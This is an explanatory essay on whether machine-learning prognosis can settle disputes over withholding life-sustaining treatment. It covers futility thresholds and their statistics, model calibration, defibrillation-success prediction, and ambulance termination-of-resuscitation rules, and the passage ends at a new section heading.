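# Machine-learning prognosis and medical futility: what predictions can settle in disputes over withholding treatment

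## What quantitative futility is and what a prediction must show

Medical futility is the judgment that a treatment is not worth giving because it will not do the patient enough good. The disputes that reach ethics committees and courts mostly concern treatments that keep people alive, such as ventilators, dialysis and resuscitation. The term entered medical ethics in the 1980s. Wilkinson and Savulescu (2018), in *Ethics, conflict and medical treatment for children*, describe the hope behind it, which was that since doctors have no duty to provide futile treatment, a doctor who had shown that a treatment was futile could refuse it without being paternalistic. Open conflict is uncommon. They cite a Canadian study of 942 babies who died, in which doctors had discussed end-of-life treatment in almost 800 cases and reported difficulty reaching agreement in 12% of those.

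*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, including Savulescu, 2026) argued that machine learning (programs that find patterns in past records) could give judgments of futility a firmer factual basis. Whether it can depends on what kind of judgment futility is and what a prediction must show to be relevant to that judgment.

In a hypothetical case, a man of 74 has spent two weeks on a ventilator with pneumonia, and now his kidneys are failing. The intensive-care team does not want to start dialysis. The senior doctor tells the patient's daughter, who is his surrogate (the person who decides for a patient who cannot), that her father has perhaps one chance in a hundred of leaving the hospital alive. She answers that one in a hundred is better than nothing and that her father would take that chance. She also asks where the number comes from. A younger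 doctor adds that even if her father lived, he would probably never breathe without the ventilator, and that such a life would not be worth living for him.

The two doctors have made different claims. The senior doctor claims quantitative futility, which means that doctors should not give a treatment because its chance of benefit is too low. The younger doctor claims qualitative futility, which means that doctors should not give a treatment because the life it would preserve is of too little benefit to the patient. Either claim can be true without the other. Prince and colleagues give the example of surgery for a blocked bowel in a permanently unconscious patient. The operation may well succeed, but some would still call it futile because the patient will never be aware of anything.

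The word also has a much narrower use. In 2015 five international intensive-care societies reserved "futile" for treatments that cannot achieve their physiological goal, according to the *Position statement of the Brazilian Palliative Care Academy*. An antibiotic against a microbe known to resist it is one example. Wilkinson and Savulescu think this is the only clear definition people agree on, but that it is nearly useless in practice, because families and doctors disagree about treatments with a small chance of working, not about chest compressions for a patient who has been dead for hours. Dialysis for the man of 74 would clean his blood, so it is not futile on the narrow definition.

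### One hundred failures in a row

In 1990, the American physician Lawrence Schneiderman, with Nancy Jecker and Albert Jonsen, proposed the best-known threshold for quantitative futility: doctors should regard a treatment as futile if it had failed in the last 100 cases. The cases could come from published data or from doctors' own unpublished experience, as Smith (1993) explains in *Futile medical treatment and patient consent*. The proposal also included a qualitative test, under which treatment was futile if it merely preserved permanent unconsciousness or could not end a patient's dependence on intensive care.

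A hundred failures do not show that the hundred-and-first attempt will fail. What they do show takes a line of algebra. Suppose the treatment truly works in a share *p* of cases. The chance that it fails once is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it fails *n* times running is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times, or (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Now find the value of *p* at which such a run would be just barely believable, which by convention means a chance of 5%:

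(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For *n* = 100 this gives 2.95%. Any higher true success rate would produce 100 straight failures less than 5% of the time, so statisticians treat 2.95% as the upper limit on the true rate, with 95% confidence. Dividing 3 by *n* gives nearly the same answer. The limit falls slowly as the run of failures lengthens.

| Failures in a row | Highest true success rate the run allows (95% bound) |
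|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The conventional 95% confidence level is a choice, and *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the full formula over the shortcut because it lets the user pick another level. If someone wants 99% confidence before letting a patient die, 100 failures still allow a success rate of up to 4.5%, and it takes 459 failures to bring that limit below 1%.

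People often remember the 1990 rule, which counts a treatment as futile if its last 100 cases all failed, as stricter than it was. *Expensive care?*, an article on how resources should limit intensive care, summarises it as a chance of success below 1%. A hundred failures in a row cannot establish that. A treatment that saves exactly 1 patient in 100 has a 37% chance of failing 100 times in a row, and one that saves 2 in 100 has a 13% chance. Applied literally, the rule would also be unstable. A treatment with a steady 1% success rate would count as futile about 37% of the time, and whenever a patient survived, it would stop counting as futile for at least the next 100 patients.

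The bound can also mislead in the other direction. Drug regulators use the same shortcut to set an upper limit on the risk of a side effect that nobody in a trial has suffered, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that it can make unobserved events look more frequent than they are. Three percent is only the upper limit after 100 failures, and the true figure may be zero. So if the senior doctor's "one in a hundred" came from a run of 100 deaths, it would have been more accurate to tell the daughter "somewhere between none and three in a hundred".

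The 1990 rule is still defensible. Counting cases can't prove that a treatment never works, so a doctor who waited for proof would never stop treating. The argument for a threshold above zero concerns the patients whom treatment doesn't save. If resuscitation works once in a hundred attempts, always attempting it puts ninety-nine dying people through it to save one. The difficulty with the rule is that it needs a hundred cases to count.

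### Which hundred patients?

The man of 74 has pneumonia and failing kidneys, and has spent two weeks on a ventilator. Suppose he also has diabetes and a weak heart. His doctors could calculate the success rate of dialysis among everyone who ever started it in intensive care, only those already on a ventilator, or only those over 70 with pneumonia and diabetes. Each group gives a different rate, and nothing in the data makes one group the right choice. Wilkinson and Savulescu give the example of a new cancer drug, where the group could be anything from everyone who has taken it to patients of similar age and general health with the same type of tumour. A large mixed group gives a precise figure that may be wrong for this patient. Matching patients more closely makes the figure more relevant but leaves so few of them that the margin of error is enormous. Statisticians call this the bias-variance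 trade-off, and more careful counting does not remove it.

A hospital soon runs out of cases when it divides patients into more specific groups. Ten yes-or-no facts about a patient (diabetic or not, over 70 or not, and so on) define 1,024 groups. To see 299 failures in every group, a hospital would need more than 300,000 patients, spread evenly across the groups and all given the treatment. Real patients are not spread evenly, and treatment changes while the cases accumulate, so a series that goes back fifteen years partly describes care that is no longer given.

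Sometimes no comparable patient has received the treatment in dispute. Charlie Gard was a British baby with a rare genetic disease that deprives cells of energy. In 2017 his parents and his hospital went to court over whether he should have an experimental treatment called nucleoside therapy. Doctors had reported only 15 cases of his form of the disease, and no patient with it had received the therapy. With *n* = 0 the formula allows any success rate from 0 to 100%. The judge nevertheless found the prospect of benefit "as close to zero as makes no difference", relying on expert evidence about the disease and the drug. Wilkinson and Savulescu object to calling an untried treatment futile merely because evidence is lacking. They point out that in 1941 there was no clinical evidence that penicillin would help a man with a serious infection.

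Some hospitals wrote standards like the 1990 ones into policy. *Medical futility in intensive care* reports that these hospitals found the standards very difficult to apply to actual cases, because the combination of circumstances in each case made clear-cut conclusions doubtful.

A prognostic model, a formula or trained program that turns facts about a patient into a predicted chance of an outcome, is meant to fill this gap. It does not need a hundred men just like this one. It can estimate the effect of age from everybody in the records and the effect of kidney failure from everybody whose kidneys failed, and then combine them. This assumes that the effects combine in him roughly as they did in other people. The developers can check that assumption if the records include many patients fairly like him. If he is unusual, the program will still produce a prediction, but they mostly cannot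 check the assumption behind it.

The 2018 book and the 2026 paper share two authors but take different views of using more detail about each patient. Wilkinson and Savulescu expected finer detail, especially genetic detail, to make futility harder to establish, since the more exactly doctors describe a patient, the fewer past patients match the description. Prince and colleagues count the ability to use many individual factors as a strength of machine learning. Both views can be right, because a model can give a more specific number than a doctor could and have fewer relevant cases behind it. Testing is then needed to show how reliable that number is.

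### The chance and the threshold

The daughter raised two objections at the bedside, one about fact and one about value. "Where does the number come from?" is a factual question about her father's chance. "One in a hundred is better than nothing" disputes the value judgment that such a chance is too low to act on. Prince and colleagues make the same distinction, calling the first problem epistemological (about what anyone can know) and the second normative (about what anyone ought to do). A judgment of quantitative futility needs both a prediction, which addresses only the factual question, and a futility threshold (the chance of benefit below which a treatment counts as futile), which addresses only the question of value.

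Better data cannot set the threshold for futility. If a perfect model put the man's chance at exactly 1%, the senior doctor and the daughter would agree on the number but still disagree about dialysis. She might point out, as Prince and colleagues do, that a person can reasonably want a very small chance when the alternative is certain death. Smith concluded in 1993 that more quantitative data would in most cases not spare physicians the value judgment. The American Medical Association's ethics council (CEJA) wrote in *Medical Futility in End-of-Life Care* (1996) that the meaning of "futility" involves a value judgment.

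There is also no customary threshold. In a Japanese survey, *Can physicians' judgments of futility be accepted by patients?*, the physicians who gave a figure ranged from 0% to 80%, with a median of 10%. *The ethics of blood stewardship and quantitative futility assessments* says that in the care of severe injuries, the term "quantitative futility" is used with thresholds such as a 90% or 95% likelihood of death. Those thresholds would allow doctors to stop when as many as 10 or 5 patients in 100 might live, a far looser standard than the one from 1990.

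Values also enter earlier, when somebody decides what counts as success. The courts disagreed about this in the English case of David James. He was 68 and had been in intensive care for a long time after surgery for colon cancer, and his doctors asked for permission to withhold resuscitation and support for his circulation and kidneys. The first judge asked whether the treatments would be ineffective or of no benefit to him, was not convinced that he had no chance of recovery, and refused. In the Court of Appeal, Sir Alan Ward asked whether the treatments offered a real prospect of curing or at least easing the underlying illness, and found them futile. The Supreme Court held that the first judge had used the right test, though it noted that by the time of the appeal James had become so ill that the treatments were futile even by that test. A model could have estimated the chance of success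 under either test, but the courts would still have had to choose between them.

So a prediction can at most settle the factual part of the dispute, once people have chosen an outcome and a threshold. That would still be valuable, because some families overestimate the chances, some doctors overstate their certainty, and a disagreement about whether the chance is 1% or 10% ought to have an answer.

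### How a model is trained and scored

Developers start with the records of past patients. Each record contains the facts available at a fixed moment, such as 24 hours after admission, and a label. The label is the recorded outcome used to train and score the model, such as "alive after 30 days". The training program gives each fact a weight, then repeatedly predicts the outcomes, compares its predictions with the labels, and adjusts the weights to reduce the error. Developers hold back some records for scoring because a model with enough adjustable weights can fit the patients it was trained on almost perfectly and still do badly on new ones.

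The label, meaning the outcome a model is trained to predict, determines what its prediction means, so a chance of being alive after 30 days is not a chance of going home. For a dispute about futility, the patients in the records must also have actually received the treatment. A patient who died after doctors stopped the ventilator has the same label as one who died while still on it. If the doctors stopped because they expected death, the patient's death seems to confirm their judgment. A model can learn this self-fulfilling prophecy like any other pattern in the records.

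Papers most often report a model's discrimination, meaning how well it ranks patients by risk. They usually measure it with the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome got a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who did not. If three patients who died had predicted risks of 90%, 70% and 40%, and two who lived had 50% and 20%, there are six ways to pair a patient who died with one who lived. The patient who died has the higher predicted risk in five of those pairs, so the AUC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

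A high AUC is desirable, but it cannot by itself justify withholding treatment, because it depends only on the order of the scores. If every predicted risk were halved, the AUC would stay the same, but a patient with a predicted 90% risk of death would now have a predicted risk of 45%. A 1% survival threshold therefore requires calibration, the agreement between predicted chances and observed frequencies. Among patients given a 1% chance of survival by a calibrated model, about 1 in 100 survives. Calibration is also insufficient by itself, because a model that gave every patient the ward's average risk would be calibrated across the ward, but its predictions would not distinguish between patients.

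Futility judgments depend on calibration at the extreme low end of predicted survival, where there are few patients to check it on. Suppose a test includes 100 patients with a predicted survival of 1%, and one of them lives. This matches the prediction exactly, but if their true chance of survival were 4%, there would still be about a 9% probability of seeing one survivor or none. A model can therefore pass a check of its overall calibration, which depends mainly on the many patients in the middle of the range, and still be off by a factor of four in the only range where anyone would use it to refuse treatment.

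Many models flag every patient whose predicted risk of death passes some cut-off. The relevant measure is then the positive predictive value, which is the share of flagged patients who die. It depends on the model and also heavily on the ward where the model is used.

Suppose a model flags half of the patients who will die despite treatment and only 1% of those who will survive. Two wards each test it on 1,000 patients. In one ward 700 will die, and in the other 300 will.

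| | 700 of 1,000 die | 300 of 1,000 die |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and die | 350 | 150 |
| Flagged, but survive | 3 | 7 |
| All flagged | 353 | 157 |
| Share of flags that are wrong | 0.8% | 4.5% |
| Predictive value | 99.2% | 95.5% |

The same model ranks patients equally well in both wards. A hospital with a 1% futility threshold could act on the flags in the first ward. In the second, it would be refusing treatment to a group in which more than 4 in 100 would have lived, because that ward has more survivors to flag by mistake and fewer deaths to flag correctly. With these error rates, the flags meet a 1% standard only in wards where at least 66% of patients die. The flags in both wards would meet the looser 95% standard from trauma care.

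The table also shows that 647 patients in the first ward get no flag, and 350 of them die. The absence of a flag therefore cannot settle a family's dispute over treatment for one of these patients.

In practice, a model's error rates tend to change along with the death rate, so holding them fixed was a favourable assumption. Hospitals differ in which patients they admit, what they measure, how they record it and when they stop treatment. A model therefore needs external validation, a test on patients from hospitals or years not used to build it. Prince and colleagues note that most of the data behind medical AI is in English and comes from clinics in the United States, and conclude that tools may need training on local data and then validation in the community that will use them.

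Such a test has to be large, for the same reason that 100 cases were too few. Three of 353 flagged patients survived, which is 0.8%, but with 95% confidence the true rate could be as high as about 2.2%. If 299 flagged patients in a row died, the upper bound would fall below 1%, and the first ward would need to test about 850 patients to get that many flags. But if the model's true error rate there is 0.8%, 299 deaths in a row are unlikely. To distinguish 0.8% from 1%, the ward would need roughly 10,000 flagged patients, out of nearly 30,000 tested.

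## Cardiac arrest: whether a shock will work and when to stop

Prince and colleagues support their case for machine learning with programs that predict whether a defibrillator shock will work. In some ways this is the easiest place to test that case, because a crew can learn within a minute or so whether a shock worked, and researchers have recordings of thousands of shocks, many more than the 100 cases that the 1990 rule required. But these programs concern whether to give the next shock now, which is a separate decision from the one a judgment of futility is about, whether to stop resuscitation altogether.

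### What counts as a successful shock

In ventricular fibrillation, the electrical signals in the heart's main pumping chambers become chaotic, so the muscle quivers and pumps no blood. Chest compressions (the main part of cardiopulmonary resuscitation, or CPR) keep some blood moving, but an electric shock is needed to end the fibrillation. *Wolf Creek XVIII Part 3* (Koster, Kudenchuk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the shock does this. Only 4–10% of the current reaches the heart. With modern devices, the electric field must exceed about 4 volts per centimetre throughout the heart muscle. Modern defibrillators reverse the current partway through the shock. The first phase stops the fibrillation and the second keeps it from restarting. Whether a shock works is also partly a matter of chance, and larger shocks are more likely to work.

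Researchers define a successful shock differently, and the definition greatly affects the success rate. Koster and colleagues count a shock as successful if the fibrillation is gone five seconds later. Magliocca, Fornari and colleagues (2025), in *Amplitude spectrum area to predict true shock-refractory ventricular fibrillation*, require an organised rhythm of at least 40 beats a minute, starting within 60 seconds. Others require the return of spontaneous circulation, meaning that the heart is pumping blood by itself again.

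| Definition of success | How often shocks achieve it |
|---|---|
| Fibrillation gone after 5 seconds | more than 85–90% |
| Organised rhythm, at least 40 beats a minute, within 60 seconds | 26% of 2,447 shocks in an Italian database |
| Circulation back immediately after the shock | a few percent |

So a model's prediction of "failure" may mean that the shock will end the fibrillation but leave the heart motionless or beating too slowly. That outcome is still bad for the patient, but it is different from the shock having no effect.

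Fibrillation also tends to come back. Before 2005, crews checked the rhythm after every shock, which interrupted compressions for 20–40 seconds. Under current guidelines, they resume compressions at once and check two minutes later, which makes it hard to distinguish a shock that failed from one that worked briefly. Magliocca and colleagues reviewed recordings of 360 Italian patients who were in fibrillation after three shocks. The fibrillation had persisted throughout in only 66 of them (18%), while in the other 294 it had stopped at least once and restarted.

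### Reading the odds from the ECG

On an ECG, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, fibrillation appears as an irregular wavy line. As the heart muscle runs out of energy, the waves become lower and slower. Amplitude spectrum area, or AMSA, reduces this to one number. Software takes about two seconds of the trace and uses a Fourier transform to break it into simple waves of different frequencies. It then multiplies the amplitude of each wave (*A*, in millivolts) by its frequency (*F*, in cycles per second, or hertz) and adds up the products:

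AMSA = *A*₁*F*₁ + *A*₂*F*₂ + … = Σ *A*ᵢ*F*ᵢ

Suppose a trace contained only two waves, one of 0.5 millivolts at 4 hertz and one of 0.3 millivolts at 10 hertz. Its AMSA would be 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 10 = 5 mV·Hz. If a few minutes later the waves had weakened to 0.4 millivolts at 3 hertz and 0.1 millivolts at 6 hertz, AMSA would be 1.8 mV·Hz. Real traces contain many more frequencies. In *Real‐Time Ventricular Fibrillation Amplitude‐Spectral Area Analysis to Guide Timing of Shock Delivery*, Aiello, Perez and colleagues (2017) included frequencies from 2 to 48 hertz and multiplied the sum by a scaling factor of 1.704. Because compressions distort the ECG, the team measured AMSA during the pauses for breaths. Their software slid the two-second window across four seconds of trace, calculated AMSA 475 times, and kept the lowest value.

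The *aMplitude spectral area of ventricular fibrillation and amiOdarone Study* reports that AMSA correlates with how much ATP, the molecule that carries energy, the heart muscle still has, which plausibly explains why AMSA predicts success. According to Aiello and colleagues, AMSA is usually highest when fibrillation begins, falls while the patient goes untreated, and rises again once compressions push blood through the heart muscle, levelling off after about six minutes. A low score can therefore reflect a temporary state of the heart that treatment may improve.

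The thresholds in use come from the Italian database of 2,447 shocks given to 1,050 patients. AMSA averaged 13 before shocks that worked (by the organised-rhythm definition) and 6.8 before those that failed. It ranked the shocks fairly well, with an AUC of 0.86. Researchers set an upper threshold of 15.5, above which a shock will probably work, and a lower one of 6.5, below which it will probably fail. The lower threshold misses many failures, since the average AMSA before a failed shock was slightly above 6.5.

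### Of 100 shocks withheld, how many would have worked?

The Italian researchers then tested the thresholds on a second database of 1,381 shocks given to 567 other patients. Of the shocks that crews gave at an AMSA of 6.5 or less, 98% failed. Koster and colleagues give a lower figure, 86%, for scores below 6.5. Both percentages are predictive values for failure, so if a crew withheld 100 low-scoring shocks, 2 would have worked if the first figure is right, and 14 if the second is.

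The origin of the 86% is less clear than that of the 98%. Koster and colleagues cite no data for it, but they give it just after describing the AMSA trial, an Italian experiment with 31 patients. If it comes from that trial, it is based on few shocks and has a wide margin of error.

The gap may also arise because a predictive value depends on how often shocks succeed overall, just as the predictive value of a death flag depended on the ward's death rate. If the second Italian database had the same 26% success rate as the first, low scores would have to be about 17 times as common before failed shocks as before successful ones for 98% of low-scoring shocks to fail. The table keeps that ratio fixed and changes only the overall success rate.

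| Shocks that work overall | Low-scoring shocks that fail | Working shocks lost per 100 withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 98% | 2 |
| 50% | 95% | 5 |
| 74% | 86% | 14 |

The last row has a basis in the AMSA trial, where fibrillation ended in 74% of the patients whose treatment followed the score. The exact match with 86% may well be a coincidence, since the 74% counts patients rather than shocks. But a more generous definition of success is enough to raise how often the score is wrong from 2 times in 100 to 14, even if it separates successful shocks from unsuccessful ones just as well as before.

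Even the better figure would not satisfy a doctor who set the futility threshold at 1%, though it would meet the 95% standard from trauma care. Both figures also measure the outcomes of individual shocks rather than patient survival. Most patients in the databases had more than one shock, so a patient who misses one may be saved by the next, and some patients whose hearts restart die later in hospital.

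The score also depends on conditions at the scene. Koster and colleagues note that AMSA changes with the direction in which the defibrillator records the ECG, so placing the pads slightly differently can move a patient across a threshold. *Electrocardiographic recording direction impacts ventricular fibrillation waveform measurements* calls this a potential pitfall for any protocol with fixed cut-offs. Scores are also lower in some patients with heart attacks. Crews give the drug amiodarone when shocks keep failing, and in the amiodarone study of 2,077 shocks, AMSA had an AUC of 0.81 without the drug and 0.71 with it. So the score works less well in patients who have already had several unsuccessful shocks, whose treatment someone might start to consider futile.

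### Machine learning and the 95.6% model

AMSA is a fixed formula, and machine learning can combine it with other features of the ECG. By August 2022 researchers had published 15 studies of such models, covering 5,680 patients and 29 ECG features. The best reported accuracy was 98.6%, from four seconds of ECG. The studies had a high risk of bias and reported their methods inconsistently. They also differed too much in design and in their definitions of success for anyone to sensibly pool the results or say which model was best.

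*Integration of Attributes from Non-Linear Characterization of Cardiovascular Time-Series* (Shandilya, Kurz and colleagues, 2016), one of the more careful earlier studies, built a machine-learning model from 358 shocks, 140 of which had worked, and compared it with AMSA. When both methods were set to recognise 80% of the failures, the model also recognised 74% of the shocks that worked, a real improvement on AMSA's 53.6%. A crew that obeyed the model would have avoided about 174 of the 218 failures but also withheld about 36 shocks that worked, which is 17% of all the shocks withheld. With AMSA it would have been 27%. Error rates like these may be tolerable if the crew is only going to wait two minutes and try again, but they are far too high to justify refusing treatment.

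Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced ECG feature extraction and SVM classification for predicting defibrillation success*, report a much higher accuracy, 95.6%. They trained a support vector machine, a program that looks for the boundary that best separates two groups, on 251 recordings, each with nine seconds of ECG from just before a shock. Of the 251 shocks, 195 had failed, so a program that predicted failure every time would have been right in 77.7% of cases while missing all 56 shocks that worked. A gain of 18 percentage points over that would still be impressive, but it is doubtful that it would hold for new patients.

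The headline figure of 95.6% seems to include the recordings on which Zhang and colleagues trained the model. They held back 30% of the recordings for testing, or about 76. No whole number out of 76 comes to 95.6%, but 240 out of the full 251 does. The paper's other percentages also fit this explanation, since they match a model that was right about 193 of the 195 failures and 47 of the 56 successes.

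If that reconstruction is correct, the most important number for futility is also wrong. The paper's results table gives 99.0% as the predictive value of a prediction of failure, which would mean that one of every 100 shocks a crew withheld would have worked. But 99.0% is 193 out of 195, the share of failed shocks that the model identified. The model would have predicted failure 202 times, and 9 of those shocks had worked, so the predictive value would be 95.5%, and between 4 and 5 of every 100 withheld shocks would have worked. Zhang and colleagues seem to have swapped the two measures. They also report an accuracy above 97% when they trained the model on all patients but one and tested it on the one left out, which is strange because models normally do worse on patients they were not trained on.

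The features are a second problem. The most useful one in the model was the height of the QRS complex, the tall spike that each normal heartbeat makes on an ECG. Shandilya and colleagues point out that an ECG of fibrillation has no recognisable Q, R or S points. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless report spike heights, spike widths and even average heart rates, of 110 beats a minute before successful shocks and 130 before failed ones. On a charitable reading, "QRS amplitude" is just the distance between the highest and lowest points of the trace. That could be informative, since taller waves go with a healthier heart, but it would be part of what AMSA already measures.

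Another feature, the power of the signal between 0.04 and 0.15 hertz, is harder to explain charitably. A wave at 0.04 hertz takes 25 seconds per cycle, but the recordings last only nine seconds, and a filter had already removed nearly everything below 0.5 hertz. Yet this band supposedly holds about 40% of the total power in the recordings before successful shocks. Later in the paper, Zhang and colleagues describe the same feature as covering 0.5 to 4 hertz, which would make sense for fibrillation but contradicts their formula. Nobody should use the 95.6% figure at a bedside until the model has been tested on recordings from another ambulance service.

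### Compress first, then shock

With a better model, crews would still have to decide what to do when the score is low. Researchers have tested one option, giving chest compressions before the shock.

Under the AMSA trial's protocol, the crew gave a shock immediately if the first score was at least 15.5 and otherwise began with two minutes of compressions. If the score was then under 6.5, they gave another two minutes of compressions before the shock. Aiello and colleagues had tried a more elaborate version on pigs. Their software advised a shock when AMSA reached 15, when it jumped by 30% between measurements, or when the pig had received compressions for long enough given its starting score. If none of this happened, it advised a shock anyway after 360 seconds, so a persistently low score could delay the shock by about six minutes at most.

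AMSA guidance gave encouraging but inconclusive results in pigs. Eight of the 12 pigs in the AMSA-guided group were alive after four hours, compared with 6 of the 12 that had a shock every two minutes, as the guidelines recommend. The AMSA-guided group also needed far fewer shocks, 21 against 40. A third group of 12 followed the guidelines too, except that a high AMSA could trigger an earlier shock. This happened for only 2 of the group's 62 shocks, so its treatment was almost the same as under the guidelines alone, yet only 2 of those pigs survived. Since two groups with nearly identical treatment differed by 6 survivors to 2, the difference of 8 to 6 is weak evidence that AMSA guidance improves survival.

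Two randomised trials have tested the approach in people. *Waveform analysis-guided treatment versus a standard shock-first protocol* (Freese, Jorgenson and colleagues, 2013) used a different waveform score from AMSA. In the shock-first group, defibrillators advised an immediate shock for everyone in fibrillation. In the score-guided group, they advised two minutes of CPR first for patients whose score was below a threshold. Among the 987 patients in the main analysis, 15.6% of the score-guided group left hospital alive, against 17.2% of the shock-first group. If the groups were about equal in size, the result is compatible with score guidance lowering survival by up to 6 percentage points or raising it by up to 3, so a large benefit is unlikely.

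The AMSA trial was much smaller. COVID-19 slowed recruitment, and the investigators stopped the trial early. Fibrillation ended in 14 of 19 patients (74%) in the guided group and 9 of 12 (75%) in the standard group. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.18 to 4.90, so guidance could have cut the odds of ending fibrillation to about a fifth or raised them about fivefold. The trial did show that a defibrillator can display AMSA during a real resuscitation.

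A score can predict failure well and still not help anyone, because it predicts what will happen if the crew gives a shock now. Waiting after a low score helps the patient only if a shock two minutes later has a better chance of working, and the improvement outweighs two more minutes without a heartbeat. Zhang and colleagues cite estimates that survival falls by 7–10% for each minute of untreated fibrillation and by 3–4% for each minute with prompt CPR. The crew would need to know the treatment effect, which is the difference between a patient's outcome with a treatment (here, extra compressions before the shock) and without it. A model trained on what happened after shocks that crews gave anyway can't provide this. Measuring it takes a trial, and so far the trials have found no benefit.

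None of these protocols amounts to refusing treatment. A shock interrupts compressions and can injure the heart muscle, so its timing matters, but a patient who never receives one will almost certainly die. Magliocca and colleagues likewise treat a low AMSA score as a reason to change treatment rather than withhold it. They hoped the score could identify patients whose fibrillation no ordinary shock would stop, so that crews could try something else sooner, such as moving the pads, using two defibrillators in quick succession, giving drugs earlier, or connecting the patient to a machine that takes over for the heart and lungs. The score was weak even for that purpose, with an AUC of 0.65 for distinguishing fibrillation that never stopped from fibrillation that stopped and came back.

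A patient with a poor chance with one kind of shock may have a better chance with another. Koster and colleagues report that in a Canadian trial, patients still in fibrillation after repeated shocks survived more often when crews used two defibrillators. But the technique's usefulness has not been established, according to the American Heart Association's 2025 guidelines.

Magliocca and colleagues' data do contain a group in which continued treatment looks close to futile: 57 patients with known outcomes whose fibrillation had persisted through three shocks. Ordinary shocks later restored an organised rhythm in two of them, one on the sixth shock and the other on the fourteenth. Two of the 57 left hospital alive, but none was alive six months later. Even after 57 failures in a row, the true six-month survival rate could still be as high as 5% under the formula behind the 1990 rule. The crews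 identified these patients by trying three shocks, a much more direct method than predicting the result of the first.

### When ambulance crews stop

In England in 2022, ambulance services attempted resuscitation on more than 34,400 people, according to *Development of a national consensus guideline for termination of resuscitation* (Smyth, Brown and colleagues, 2026). Crews stopped at the scene in 58% of cases, and only 7.8% of all the patients survived. Quantitative futility comes up in cardiac arrest when crews decide whether to stop, and researchers have been writing explicit rules for that decision for decades.

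A termination-of-resuscitation rule is a short checklist. *Validation of the Termination of Resuscitation Rules in Detroit* (Husain, Chalek and colleagues, 2025) describes the rule for basic life support, which Detroit adopted in June 2018. It applies to adults whose heart did not stop because of an injury. It recommends stopping if the ambulance crew did not see the collapse, nobody has given a shock, and circulation has not returned. The rule therefore never recommends stopping for a patient who has had a shock. AMSA can only be measured in people with fibrillation, whom crews normally shock, so the shock models and this rule deal with almost entirely different patients.

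Researchers in this field commonly accept a rule for stopping resuscitation if fewer than 1% of the patients it picks out would have survived with continued treatment. Cardiac arrest is one of the few areas of medicine where something like the 1990 threshold guides everyday decisions. The number of preventable deaths this standard allows depends on how many people the rule covers. In 2022, English crews stopped resuscitation at the scene for about 20,000 people. If a rule that only just met the standard had picked out all of them, up to 200 would have survived with continued treatment.

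Some of the reasons to accept a figure like that have nothing to do with the patient. The ambulance services in Smyth and colleagues' survey wanted to avoid unnecessary journeys because CPR in a moving vehicle is dangerous for staff, and because a crew on its way to hospital cannot answer another call. These concerns are legitimate, but they are about safety and rationing, which Prince and colleagues warn that doctors do not always clearly separate from futility. Telling a relative that the crew stopped because the patient had less than a 1% chance of survival is different from saying that the crew was needed elsewhere.

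Existing rules would work badly for English crews in any case. Smyth and colleagues found 43 studies of termination rules, from 11 countries. All were observational, and only one tested a rule in actual use. Most came from places where very few patients survive, which makes a rule look safer than it would be where more do. Suppose a rule wrongly picks out one in ten of the people who would survive and correctly picks out half of those who would die. If 2% of patients survive, about 0.4% of the people it picks out would have lived, well within the standard. At 8% survival, roughly the English figure, that share rises to 1.7% and the rule fails. When Smyth and colleagues modelled the published rules at survival rates of 8%, 10% and 12%, the number of missed survivors rose substantially.

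Smyth and colleagues also ran 29 rules on records from the national cardiac arrest registry. Four of the rules recommended stopping resuscitation for only about 1 in 100 of the people who survived. But these four recommended stopping in fewer than 10% of all cases, which makes them little help to a crew. Three other rules recommended stopping for 45–55% of the people who survived. Smyth and colleagues concluded that none of the existing rules would help paramedics decide whether to take a patient to hospital.

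The resulting national guideline therefore rests on consensus among clinicians, ambulance services, and patient and public representatives rather than on any single rule. It lets crews stop resuscitation whatever the patient's heart rhythm, so unlike the Detroit rule it can apply to someone in fibrillation. The interviews behind the guideline suggest that people were troubled by more than the chance of survival. Ambulance staff said they often felt obliged to continue when they expected the patient either to die or to live very badly. The worry that a patient would live very badly is about qualitative futility, which survival statistics don't measure. Relatives needed to know that the crew had done everything possible, but some were distressed by how long the attempt went on.

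### What the records leave out

Smyth and colleagues scored the rules only on patients whom crews had taken to hospital with CPR still under way, about 16% of the total. To find a rule's mistakes, researchers need patients for whom it recommended stopping but who lived because the crew carried on. If the crew stopped, researchers cannot tell from the death whether the rule was wrong, because stopping may have caused the death and made the prediction self-fulfilling.

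This gets worse once a service adopts a rule. Suppose 1,000 people meet the criteria for stopping, and 20 of them (2%) would survive with continued treatment. Crews follow the rule and stop treating 900, but continue treating the other 100. If those 100 are typical, 2 of them survive. The registry then shows 2 survivors among the 1,000 people who met the criteria, or 0.2%. Because crews followed the rule, it appears to meet a standard of less than 1% survival, even though 2% would have survived with continued treatment.

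Looking only at the 100 would give the right answer in this example, because they are typical. But real crews choose whom to keep treating. Some told Smyth and colleagues that they felt obliged to continue if the patient was young, even after more than 30 minutes without any electrical activity in the heart. The people crews take to hospital probably differ from those they leave, so it is hard to say how a rule would have performed on those they left.

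Machine learning does not get around this, since it learns from the same records. Developers have built many models of survival, return of circulation and recovery of brain function after cardiac arrest, enough for a meta-analysis, *Application of Machine Learning for Patients With Cardiac Arrest* (Wei, Guo and colleagues, 2025). A recent model, described in *Predicting 30-day survival after in-hospital cardiac arrest*, uses a national register of arrests in hospital, where about 35% of patients survive. Most people whose hearts stop in hospital are not in that register, because they had an order not to attempt resuscitation. A model trained on it can estimate the chances of patients whom doctors had already thought worth resuscitating, but it has no outcomes to learn from for patients with orders, whose treatment is the kind that families and doctors dispute. Many of those who survive the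 arrest reach intensive care in a coma, where doctors again have to decide whether to continue treatment, and their decisions again become part of the data.

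## Coma after cardiac arrest: learning from patients whose treatment was stopped

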